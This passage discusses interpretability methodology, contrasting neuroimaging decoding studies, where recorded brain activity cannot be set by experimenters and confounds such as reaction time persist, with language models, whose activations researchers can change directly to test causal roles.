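A null result is harder to interpret because the model may have another copy of the information, or may use it for something the researchers didn't measure. A direction can also be useful for detection without driving the answer, as Ying and colleagues found with their general truth direction.

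Ordinary brain scanning doesn't allow this kind of test. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, define a cause as something that changes the outcome when an experimenter sets it to different values. Experimenters can randomise what volunteers see, so if brain activity differs, the stimulus caused the difference. But a scanner only records brain activity, so if activity in a region predicts a response, that activity may have caused the response, or a third process may have caused both.

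Randomising the stimulus or the task doesn't remove the confound either. In Todd and colleagues' experiment, the rule could have caused a difference in prefrontal activity just by making people slower. It would then be true that the rule affected activity in the region, but the region would not have to represent the rule.

Weichwald and colleagues also show that a decoder can rely on activity that the stimulus doesn't affect, as in the example where the second activation cancels difficulty. They suggest that this is what Todd and colleagues meant by a confound. But that description fits the cancelling example better than it fits a reaction-time confound, which requires activity to differ between the rules within each person.

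Some brain experiments do control neural activity. Haufe and colleagues mention optogenetics, in which experimenters control neurons with light and can then measure the effect on behaviour. In a language model, researchers can change any activation and rerun the same input with everything else held fixed.
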